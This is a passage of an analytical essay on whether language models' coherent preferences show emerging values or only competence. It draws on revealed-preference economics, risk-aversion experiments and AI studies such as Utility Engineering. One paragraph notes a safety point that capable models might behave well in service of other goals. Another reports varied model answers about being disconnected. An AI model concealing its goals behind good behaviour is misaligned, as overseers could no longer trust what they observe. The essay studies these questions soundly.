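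If models shared one ranking and differed only in noise, weak models should agree more with strong models than with each other. But Wang and colleagues found that, in preferences over work tasks, weak models tended to agree more with other weak models, and strong models with other strong ones, so noise can't be the whole explanation there. They suggest that the two groups were trained differently or that some preferences emerge with capability. Weak models might also share shortcuts. Agreement was modest in general, though, with typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 over just nine sectors of the economy.

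Shared knowledge would make models converge even if the measurements were perfect. If two models' rankings of cities by size each correlate with the true ranking at r, and their errors are unrelated, the two rankings correlate with each other at r², which is 0.25 for r = 0.5 and 0.90 for r = 0.95. Capable models would therefore converge on city sizes because they know more about cities. If they also know more about what people call good, and answer accordingly, their utilities would converge in the same way.

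The moral dilemmas provide a little evidence for this. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking, which protects children and pregnant women, correlates at 0.68 with the most common ranking among people. The overall rankings of Gemma 4 31B and the smaller Gemma 3 12B correlate at only 0.06. But this is only one pair of models, and they also differ in how their developer trained them.

Mazeika and colleagues might accept most of this, since they too trace the convergence to training data. They argue that the convergence matters whatever its cause, because utilities have more structure than ordinary biases and models may act on those utilities. People also learn many of their values from a common culture, so values from a shared source can still be real. But if shared knowledge is enough to produce convergence, convergence adds little to the case that capable models have values.

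Researchers could measure the remaining agreement by asking each model both which outcome it prefers and which outcome most people would prefer. Suppose two models' utilities correlate with each other at 0.85, and each correlates at 0.9 with the same ranking of what most people would prefer. The partial correlation, which removes the part that both share with that ranking, is (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.21. Most of the models' agreement would then be about what people like. The models could still hold those preferences as their own, but a larger partial correlation would be harder to explain by knowledge of people alone.

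## How do economists separate preferences from mistakes in people?

People who know what they want still make mistakes, so economists faced this problem long before language models existed. They have developed tests of whether choices fit one set of preferences, and ways to judge how much evidence a pass provides.

### Two shopping trips

Economists use revealed-preference tests to infer what people prefer from what they choose at given prices. Suppose a shopper spends €20 on fruit on Monday and another €20 on Tuesday, after the prices have changed.

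| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought for €20 | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €1 | €2 | 4 apples, 8 pears | €13 |
| Tuesday | €2 | €1 | 9 apples, 2 pears | €16 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and had €7 left for more fruit, so buying Monday's basket reveals a preference for it. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would have cost only €16, yet the shopper bought Tuesday's basket. If more fruit is always better, no utility function is consistent with both choices.

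The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this in chains of any number of baskets. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies this rule exactly when some well-behaved utility function would produce all of them. Many functions may fit the same choices.

A violation can be trivial or serious, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency index, which measures how far budgets must shrink to remove every contradiction. Monday's basket cost 80% of Tuesday's budget. If we cut both budgets to 80%, Tuesday's choice no longer shows that the shopper passed up a cheaper basket, and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.80, compared with 1 for perfectly consistent choices.

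The index depends only on the easiest link to break. It would stay at 0.80 even if Tuesday's basket had cost €5 on Monday instead of €13. The money-pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, counts both links. A trader could buy Monday's basket at Tuesday's prices for €16 and sell it to the shopper on Monday for €20. The trader could then buy Tuesday's basket at Monday's prices for €13 and sell it to the shopper on Tuesday for €20, making a total profit of €11.

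### What a pass is worth

Some revealed-preference tests are almost impossible to fail. If prices stay the same and only the budget grows, no two choices can contradict each other, provided the shopper spends all the money. The fruit example is also easy to pass. We calculate that a shopper who picked a random point on each day's budget line would contradict themselves only one time in nine.

Bronars therefore proposed in 1987 that researchers run the same test on simulated people who choose at random. The test's power is the share of these simulated people who fail, which is 11% in the fruit example.

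*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used a much more powerful test. It gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budget lines each. On each line, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one, knowing that a fair draw would decide which account counted. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, and participants received real money for one randomly selected round.

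None of the 25,000 random choosers that Choi and colleagues simulated passed this test, compared with 22.8% of the real participants. The average efficiency index was 0.881 for the participants and 0.659 for the random choosers. In this experiment, we should therefore expect an index of about 0.66 from someone with no preferences, even though it may sound moderately consistent.

*How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand* (Beatty and Crawford, 2010) combines the pass rate with the difficulty of the test, using a measure of predictive success from Selten (1991). The measure is the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. A score of zero means that people pass no more often than random choosers would. The table shows our calculations for the fruit example and the Dutch experiment.

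| Test | People who pass | Random choosers who pass | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fruit budgets, if every shopper passed | 100% | 89% | 0.11 |
| 25 budget lines, no violations allowed | 22.8% | 0% | 0.23 |
| 25 budget lines, index above 0.925 | over 50% | about 5% | over 0.45 |

A test that everyone passes can thus be weaker evidence for utility maximisation than one that most people fail. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change how well economic theory appears to perform.

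The coin-tossing baseline in *Utility Engineering* has the same purpose as Bronars's simulation. A fixed habit can still pass a consistency test, as with the flat curves in the ladder study. For example, a shopper who always spends half the money on apples and half on pears never violates GARP, whatever the prices.

### Consistency, education and wealth

Better-educated participants were more consistent in the Dutch experiment, with an average index of 0.899 in the highest of three education groups and 0.863 in the lowest. Younger participants also scored higher, averaging 0.920 among those under 35 and 0.843 among those aged 65 and over. However, scores varied much more within groups than between them. The standard deviation was about 0.14 in every education group, roughly four times the gap between the highest and lowest averages.

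Choi and colleagues also report that household wealth was 15–19% higher for each additional standard deviation of consistency, measured in the person who mainly managed the household's finances. They controlled for income, education, occupation and household structure, and the estimate changed little when they added measures of risk tolerance, conscientiousness and expected lifespan.

They interpret the index as a measure of decision-making quality. On their view, people who are worse at making decisions may choose differently than they would with better skills. The link with wealth supports this interpretation, since a score that reflected only trouble with the experiment's graphs would be less likely to predict wealth. But the evidence is correlational, and managing more money could also give people practice with such trade-offs.

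General intelligence doesn't seem to explain the whole link between the index and wealth. The index had a correlation of only 0.19 with scores on a three-question test of whether people reflect before answering. When Choi and colleagues controlled for those scores, the index still predicted wealth, though somewhat less strongly. Three questions are a rough measure of cognitive ability, so a fuller test might have explained more of the link.

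Economists mainly attribute the greater consistency of more educated people to skill, whereas Mazeika and colleagues interpret the greater consistency of more capable models as the emergence of values. The economists assume that less consistent people also have preferences but act on them less reliably. This is a natural assumption about people, who have needs and plans outside the laboratory, but whether a small language model has preferences is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

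Choi and colleagues also simulated people who had the same utility function but differed in how strongly utility affected their choices. Each simulated person chose an allocation x with probability proportional to e^(γU(x)), where U(x) is the allocation's utility and γ is the person's sensitivity to utility differences. Two people with identical preferences can therefore have very different efficiency scores if their values of γ differ. Raising γ has the same effect as lowering a language model's temperature.

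A high score doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Someone who put every point in the blue account would score a perfect 1, even though the red account was equally likely to count and would often have given more points. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the score. The colour of an account shouldn't matter, so a sensible chooser should stay consistent. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

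This check resembles asking a language model each question in both orders. The stricter score did not help predict wealth once Choi and colleagues included the original score. They suggest the stricter score may be a noisier measure of the same ability.

### Errors that look like caution

Random mistakes can also distort what people appear to prefer. Several experiments have found that people with lower cognitive ability were more averse to risk. *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) showed that this link could come from random mistakes combined with the design of the questions.

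In a common design, people make ten choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one, and researchers count the safe choices. In one list of choices that Andersson and colleagues used, the safer lottery always paid 30 or 50 Danish kroner with equal probability. The riskier one paid 5 kroner or a larger prize, which rose from 60 kroner in the first choice to 220 in the last. Most people should choose the safer lottery at first and then switch to the riskier one.

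Suppose a person would make n safe choices without errors, but on a share e of the rows picks at random. The expected number of safe choices is then

n(1 − e/2) + (10 − n)(e/2) = n + (5 − n)e.

Random errors therefore pull the count of safe choices towards 5, the middle of the list. Someone who cares only about the average payout should make two safe choices. If that person picks at random on 40% of the rows, the expected count is 3.2, which looks like risk aversion.

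Andersson and colleagues also used a second list, on which people with ordinary risk aversion switch later. The table shows our calculations for two people with the same mild risk aversion, one of whom makes errors.

| | Safe choices without errors | Expected safe choices with 40% random answers | Error-prone person appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with an early switch | 3 | 3.8 | more risk averse |
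| List with a late switch | 7 | 6.2 | less risk averse |

If people with lower cognitive ability make more errors, they should seem more cautious on the first list and less cautious on the second. In the paper's 2013 working version, the correlation between cognitive ability and the number of safe choices was −0.073 on the first list (1,756 people) and +0.114 on the second (1,142 people). The signs were also opposite among the 905 people who completed both lists. A stable link between ability and risk aversion would have the same sign on both lists.

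Andersson and colleagues then combined the two lists and fitted a model of risk aversion and noise. When only risk aversion could vary with ability, more able people seemed slightly less risk averse. When noise could vary too, the estimated difference in risk aversion halved and was no longer statistically significant, while more able people's choices were clearly less noisy. The uncertainty was about as large as the estimate, so a small real link between ability and risk aversion remains possible, and the change of sign between the lists is stronger evidence than the model's estimates.

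A comparison of language models could go wrong in the same way. Suppose researchers ask several models to choose between a car and each sum of money on a list, and most of the sums are worth more to the models than the car. Models that answer more randomly will choose the car more often, and so appear to value it more. They will appear to value it less if most of the sums are worth less to them than the car. Researchers could check for this by using both kinds of list, as Andersson and colleagues did.

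Balanced lists can't correct a cycle rate, however, because errors usually raise it whichever pairs are used, so researchers have to measure the randomness in people's choices separately.

### Cycles in human choices

Psychologists have similarly debated whether people's preferences form cycles. In 1969, Amos Tversky reported such cycles in choices between gambles, each of which offered a slightly larger prize but slightly worse odds than the next. Some people tended to choose the larger prize when two gambles were similar and the better odds when they were very different.

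In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They argued that a cycle among someone's majority choices does not prove that the person ever had cyclic preferences. The person might have ranked the options differently on different occasions, as in the earlier example of a model that mixes three rankings. Many of the data sets were consistent with such a mixture of rankings.

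A mixture of rankings still makes a testable prediction. Any single ranking of A, B and C can include at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so the probabilities of these three choices can add up to at most 2 in a mixture. If each probability is 60%, the total is 1.8, and a mixture can explain the cycle.

Sampling variation makes small violations hard to establish. Suppose a person makes each choice twenty times and picks A over B, B over C and C over A fifteen times each. The observed rates add up to 2.25, which is above the limit of 2. But if the true probability of each choice were two-thirds, the sum would be exactly at the limit, and we calculate that the three counts would still total at least 45 about 11% of the time. Even this apparently clear cycle would therefore not be enough to reject the mixture.

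The test also has little power with only three options. If we drew the three choice probabilities uniformly at random, two-thirds of the draws would satisfy the mixture's limits. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would satisfy them too, with a total of 1.5. Failing to find real cycles is therefore weak evidence that someone has a ranking, especially if their choices are close to 50–50. More options make the test stricter, because every set of three must stay within the limits.

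### Rationality tests for language models

In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using tests from decision theory to evaluate and train language models. Andrews argues that theorems like Afriat's are useful because a model's choices pass the test if and only if some utility function fits them. If the choices pass, no further test of the same choices can show that they are inconsistent with utility maximisation. Researchers can also generate as many questions as they like without correct answers or human ratings.

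Besides budget choices, Andrews suggests testing stated probabilities. If a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain, it should be willing to pay €0.60 for a bet that pays €1 if it rains and €0.60 for a bet that pays €1 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet will win, so the model pays €1.20, receives €1 and loses €0.20 whatever the weather. The size of this guaranteed loss measures the inconsistency. Another test covers investment choices, where the model's beliefs and preferences have to fit together.

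Andrews also cites Chen and others (2023), who gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks involving risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, so near-perfect consistency on some tasks does not require much capability. But each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and Andrews expects richer tasks to be harder.

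Andrews would use these measures as penalties in training as well as scores for evaluation, but stresses that coherence is not sufficient for good behaviour. A model could pass every test with beliefs and goals that "could be terrible", so developers would still need other ways to judge its goals. A model could also reduce the budget penalty to zero by always spending half of its budget on each good, without considering what the goods are.

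## Can coherence be separated from competence in principle?

Better experiments may not fully separate coherence from competence, because a system may need some competence to have preferences at all. The argument is that a system must represent two outcomes to prefer one to the other, and that representing an outcome is a competence.

### The argument from representation

The first premise holds for preferences over outcomes but not for orderly choices in general, and coherence measures record only choices. The alphabetical rule described earlier always picks "You receive a horse" over "You receive a kayak" without representing either a horse or a kayak. It ranks sentences rather than outcomes, so if we reword the kayak's description as "A kayak is now yours", the rule picks the kayak.

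The second premise is true, but the competence it requires is narrow. A model can know what a kayak and a horse are and still fail exams in law and chemistry. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect coherence to keep rising with general capability once a model understands the options.

Competence does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose three experts understand all the options perfectly but hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB from the earlier example. Their majority choices form a cycle, and more expertise would not remove it, because none of them has made a mistake.

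Even if the argument is sound, we can still ask whether a model's choices among outcomes it understands form one ordering, and whether that ordering extends to new cases. The ladder results are relevant because models that could rank the versions of an outcome often failed to follow that ranking in other comparisons.

Extending an ordering to new cases also takes some competence. Suppose a model consistently favours animal welfare but doesn't know that a ban on foie gras would affect geese. Its choice about the ban may not fit its other choices, and we could describe this as either ignorance or a failure to apply its values consistently.

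### Confounds, mediators and constituents

Whether we should adjust for a skill depends on how it raises the coherence score. In a multiple-choice question, a model might prefer a kayak to a horse but answer with the horse's letter, so its answer doesn't match its preference. The ability to match letters to options is a confound in this case, and correcting for it brings the score closer to what we want to measure.

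Knowledge can be a mediator rather than a confound. A model might have no firm preference between a kayak and a horse until it learns that a horse needs a stable and daily care. Its choices then become more consistent because its preferences have changed. Comparing only models with equal knowledge would exclude one of the ways values could emerge with capability.

Other skills are constituents of coherence. One is recognising that the foie gras ban concerns animal welfare, because applying a value consistently includes recognising where it applies. Adjusting for this skill would be like measuring chess skill after adjusting for the ability to see threats.

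Suppose held-out accuracy rises by 20 percentage points from a small model to a large one. Fewer letter errors account for 8 points, firmer preferences based on better knowledge for 7, and recognising connections between cases for 5. The right adjustment removes only the 8 points from letter errors and leaves the other 12. Adjusting for MMLU scores could remove all 20, because MMLU is likely to correlate with all three improvements.

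Poor comprehension can hide a model's preference, or it can mean that the model has none. If a model knows what a horse is but loses track of the options in a long prompt, a simpler prompt should reveal its preference. A simpler prompt won't help if the model doesn't know what a horse is, because it then has no preference to reveal.

### Dispositions and interpretations

One view in philosophy and economics is that preferring an option is nothing more than being disposed to choose it. This avoids speculation about hidden states and makes claims about preferences easy to test. Taken strictly, it also supports reading the trend at face value. If a small model always answers "A", then on this view that is its disposition, and it has no further preference that its incompetence could be hiding.

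But a disposition shows itself only in suitable conditions. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, even if it doesn't break when dropped. Similarly, a model might be disposed to choose the kayak but fail to do so when the answer format confuses it. We would have to say which conditions are suitable, and one obvious requirement is that the model understands the question, which makes competence part of the definition of a preference. Still, on this view, if no wording, format or aid ever brings out an ordering, we have little reason to believe that the model has one.

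The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that to interpret anyone at all, we have to assume that their attitudes largely fit together, so we can't identify someone's beliefs and desires before asking whether they are rational. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a related idea. We predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a good move. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts what it does.

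These views give Mazeika and colleagues their best philosophical support. If a model's choices fit no ordering, an interpreter has nothing to attribute to it, so a rise in coherence could be the process by which values emerge. But Davidson and Dennett require attitudes to fit together only mostly, not perfectly. A fall in the cycle rate from 25% to 5% could therefore matter a great deal for whether a model has values, while a fall from 5% to 1% might hardly matter.

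An interpreter also has to make sense of everything a system does, not only its forced choices. A model that gives the answers people expect may be just as coherent as one that ranks outcomes for itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related safety point that as systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of their goals, because behaving well can also serve other goals.

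### How cheap is a utility function?

Ajayi and colleagues cite Isaacs (2014), *Duty and knowledge*, for their objection that utility functions are easy to fit, but the objection does not depend on it. Isaacs's paper belongs to a debate about moral duties under uncertainty, and *Duty And Doubt*, a later contribution to that debate, remarks that even Isaacs does not endorse the 2014 paper's proposal.

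The objection is false if taken literally, as the coin-tossing baseline showed. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible sets of choices. Only 10! (about 3.6 million) of these are consistent rankings, so choosing at random would produce a ranking about once in ten million tries.

A perfect fit is easy to get if we may redescribe the options. We could give "a kayak when the alternative is a horse" and "a kayak when the alternative is $10" separate utilities, which would remove every cycle. But we couldn't use these utilities to predict choices between new pairs of options. Testing on held-out pairs therefore answers this version of the objection, at least for outcomes that also appear in the fitted pairs.

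A more serious version of the problem is that several explanations can fit the same choices equally well. Meacham and Weisberg argue that we can't use the theorems that derive utilities from preferences to determine what an agent's beliefs and utilities are. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses a result from Zynda (2000): if someone's preferences maximise expected utility under some set of probabilities, those preferences also maximise another quantity under degrees of belief that are not probabilities.

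A choice between a sure payment and a gamble shows why values are hard to separate from competence. Suppose a model takes $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It may understand the odds and dislike risk. Or it may be indifferent to risk but treat the even chance as if it were 35%, which makes the gamble worth only $35. The first explanation is a preference and the second is a mistake, but both lead to the same choice. To tell them apart, researchers would need other evidence, such as the model's own estimate of the odds.

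### Improving one option

The ladder test rests on the principle that improving the preferred option should not reverse a choice. Ajayi and colleagues cite Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) for this principle. It applies when the model already has a preference, but Hare's paper is also about ambivalence, where someone is torn between two options.

Being torn is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should take whichever one adds €100 to the salary. Someone torn between a well-paid job and a meaningful one may still be torn after one of them adds €100. We can use this difference to tell apart three reasons a model might split a pair 50–50. In the table, A+ is a slightly improved version of A.

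| | A+ over A | A over B | A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between A and B | nearly 100% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Torn between A and B | nearly 100% | 50% | about 50% |
| Doesn't notice the improvement | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing A+ with A checks comprehension. A language model that passes this check but still chooses A+ and B equally often understands the improvement but lacks a settled preference between A+ and B. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit this pattern. The Thurstonian model can fit it by giving B a large variance, but not if the language model also reliably prefers slightly improved versions of B to B itself.

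*Hard Choices Made Harder* treats ambivalence as a matter of desire, not belief, so learning more won't necessarily remove it. A model that understands a difficult choice well could therefore score lower on decisiveness than one that applies a crude rule.

There is also no agreed standard for how an ambivalent chooser should act under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the well-paid job and which the meaningful one, and someone adds €100 to the left envelope. The left envelope seems better because it offers the same chances plus €100. Yet if the chooser could see inside, they would have no preference between the envelopes however the coin landed, even with the extra €100. *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from this puzzle, which is Hare's, and shows that no decision theory for ambivalent choosers can satisfy a handful of plausible requirements at once.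 Making a model more competent would not settle which requirement it should give up.

### Goal-directedness relative to ability

A score can also take competence into account by comparing what a model does with what it could do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random actions, and R* is the best performance its abilities allow. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, however limited they are.

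In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks in a simulated world. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them any number of times, with some error each time. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring skill would allow it to average 17 cm but it averages only 16.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over a random pair out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. A better measurer that could average 17.4 cm but averages 16.44 cm also scores 0.6, although it builds taller towers.

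Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing each skill separately and simulating how well a model would do if it used those skills fully. Most of the eight models they tested, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models' ranking by goal-directedness was roughly the same across tasks and differed from their ranking by performance. In one task, the models had to plan two towers of similar height and then build them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building in isolation but did no better than other models on the whole task, which lowered its goal-directedness score.

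We could adapt this method to coherence. Suppose a comprehension check shows that a small model understands 80% of pairs, and suppose it answers the rest at random. Its held-out accuracy can't exceed 90%. If it reaches 82%, it achieves 32 of the 40 percentage points available above chance, or 0.8. A large model that understands every pair and reaches 90% achieves 40 of 50 points, which is also 0.8, so the two would be equally coherent relative to what they understand.

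The adaptation would have some of the same problems as the original. Combining separate skills is a skill too, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning could look like a lack of goal-directedness. Judging by their logs, the models nearly always knew how to approach the tasks, although on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that measures each block once may be following a learned preference for short answers, in which case its low score would partly reflect its values.

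### What counts as a correct answer?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure incoherence in a way that requires correct answers. Their score is the random part of a model's error (variance) divided by the total error, which also includes consistent error (bias). They want to know whether a capable system that fails would consistently pursue the wrong goal or behave erratically.

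The dependence on correct answers is easiest to see in their coding tests. If a model's code passes a particular test with probability p, then

error = 1 − p, bias² = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p),

and variance divided by error is p. For a single test, incoherence therefore equals the pass rate. A model that improves from 10% to 90% on that test becomes less error-prone but more "incoherent", rising from 0.1 to 0.9.

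This formula doesn't fully explain the results, though. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent, even though they were also more accurate. Their remaining errors must have been more consistent, and some may be due to mistakes in the answer key, for which a perfect model would be marked wrong every time. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but that trend was noisy. The clearest finding was that errors varied more when models reasoned for longer.

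A choice between a kayak and a horse has no correct answer to use as the target in the squared-error formula, where a score of 0 means perfectly coherent. If the target were each model's own most common answer, a model that picks the kayak 95% of the time would score 0.95 and one that picks it 55% of the time would score 0.55, so the steadier model would look less coherent. If the target were most people's preference, a model that always disagreed with people would score 0. That suits a study of consistent misaligned goals, but a model that always answered "A" would also score 0, because all its errors would be consistent.

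Hägele and colleagues recognise the problem, and for open-ended safety questions they report only how much the answers vary. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample. Measuring variation needs no correct answer, but like output entropy, it can't separate weak preferences from general randomness. Their finding that larger models are sometimes more incoherent does not contradict the fall in preference cycles, because the two scores measure different things.

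*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares consistency with accuracy. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji in each tweet five times at a temperature of 0.2. Consistency is how often a model repeats its most common answer, and accuracy is how often that answer is correct. Consistency exceeded accuracy by 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3, but the two were close on mathematics questions. The researchers call the tendency to return to the same stance "rigidity" and treat it as evidence of underlying values.

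Part of the gap between consistency and accuracy comes from the measure. We calculate that a model guessing at random among 20 emojis would have a consistency of about 0.29 over five runs and an accuracy of 0.05, a gap of 0.24. The observed gaps are larger, so the models repeat wrong answers. But predicting which emoji someone used is a factual task, so a repeated mistake may be a false belief. The study is good evidence that consistency can exist without competence, but weak evidence of values.

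Zhang and colleagues also asked 106 models survey questions and found that many models' answers vary less than those of any national population. However, this compares repeated answers from one model with answers from many people. One person's repeated answers would probably also vary less than a country's.

### Changing one and holding the other fixed

One way to test the roles of comprehension and values is to improve a model's understanding without changing its values, for example by giving it a short, neutral fact sheet about each outcome before it chooses. To check that the sheets are neutral, researchers could also give them to a large model that already understands the outcomes. If its ranking of the outcomes changed, the sheets would be affecting more than comprehension.

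If the sheets reduced a small model's preference cycles, researchers could compare its new ranking with the slight majorities in its earlier choices. If the two agreed, poor comprehension had probably been hiding an order that already existed in the model's preferences, and was a confound. If they had little to do with each other, the information had probably helped to form the preferences, and comprehension was a mediator. Researchers would need many answers per pair to detect such slight majorities.

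The opposite approach is to change a model's values while holding its capability fixed, which a prompt can nearly do. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer as various US politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. One competent model can therefore produce very different rankings. If each persona's choices had equally few preference cycles, coherence would reflect the model's ability to keep to a point of view more than any values of its own.

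Mazeika and colleagues went further by retraining Llama-3.1-8B to match a simulated citizens' assembly. They used 12,746 questions about pairs drawn from 373 outcomes. Llama-3.3-70B answered each question six times, each time as a different citizen with a profile based on US census data and a randomly assigned party. They trained the smaller model to give each answer with a probability equal to its share of the six responses. A second part of the training objective kept the model's internal activations on general text close to their original values, to preserve its other abilities.

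On 2,550 questions held out from training, agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Political bias also fell visibly. The model named its highest-utility option in 30.0% of free-text answers, down from 36.6%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the method mostly preserves the model's use of its utilities.

The experiment is good evidence that training can change which outcomes a model chooses without changing its size. It is weaker evidence that the new preferences extend to new cases. The researchers appear to have split the data by question, not by outcome, so the test questions mostly combine familiar outcomes in new pairs. Each outcome appears in about 68 questions, about 55 of which would be in the training set. The model could have learned roughly where the assembly ranks each outcome and applied that to the test pairs. A stricter test would leave some outcomes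 out of training entirely.

The assembly's votes are also noisy. If 70% of citizens prefer one outcome, a majority vote among six of them will match that preference only about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Majority preferences can also form cycles, as with the three experts, so the target may not have been a single ranking. Because the citizens were simulated, the retrained model may have moved towards the larger Llama model's simulation of public opinion.

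The free-text result is hard to interpret because the original model already agreed with the assembly on 73.2% of questions. An option at the top of the new ranking may also have been at the top of the old one. The most informative questions would be those where the top option changed. If the model's free-text answers followed the new ranking on those questions, the training would have changed more than how it answers "A" or "B".

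Mazeika and colleagues describe the retrained model's agreement, political position and free-text choices, but not its cycle rate or held-out fit, which is the main gap for the question of coherence. Practice with thousands of "A" or "B" questions may also have made the model better at the format. A useful control would be to train three copies of the model on the same outcomes and number of questions, one with answers from a single consistent ranking, one with answers from the reverse of that ranking, and one with answers chosen by coin toss. If all three copies kept their scores on general capability tests but only the first two had few cycles on new pairs, coherence would have changed while general capability stayed the same.
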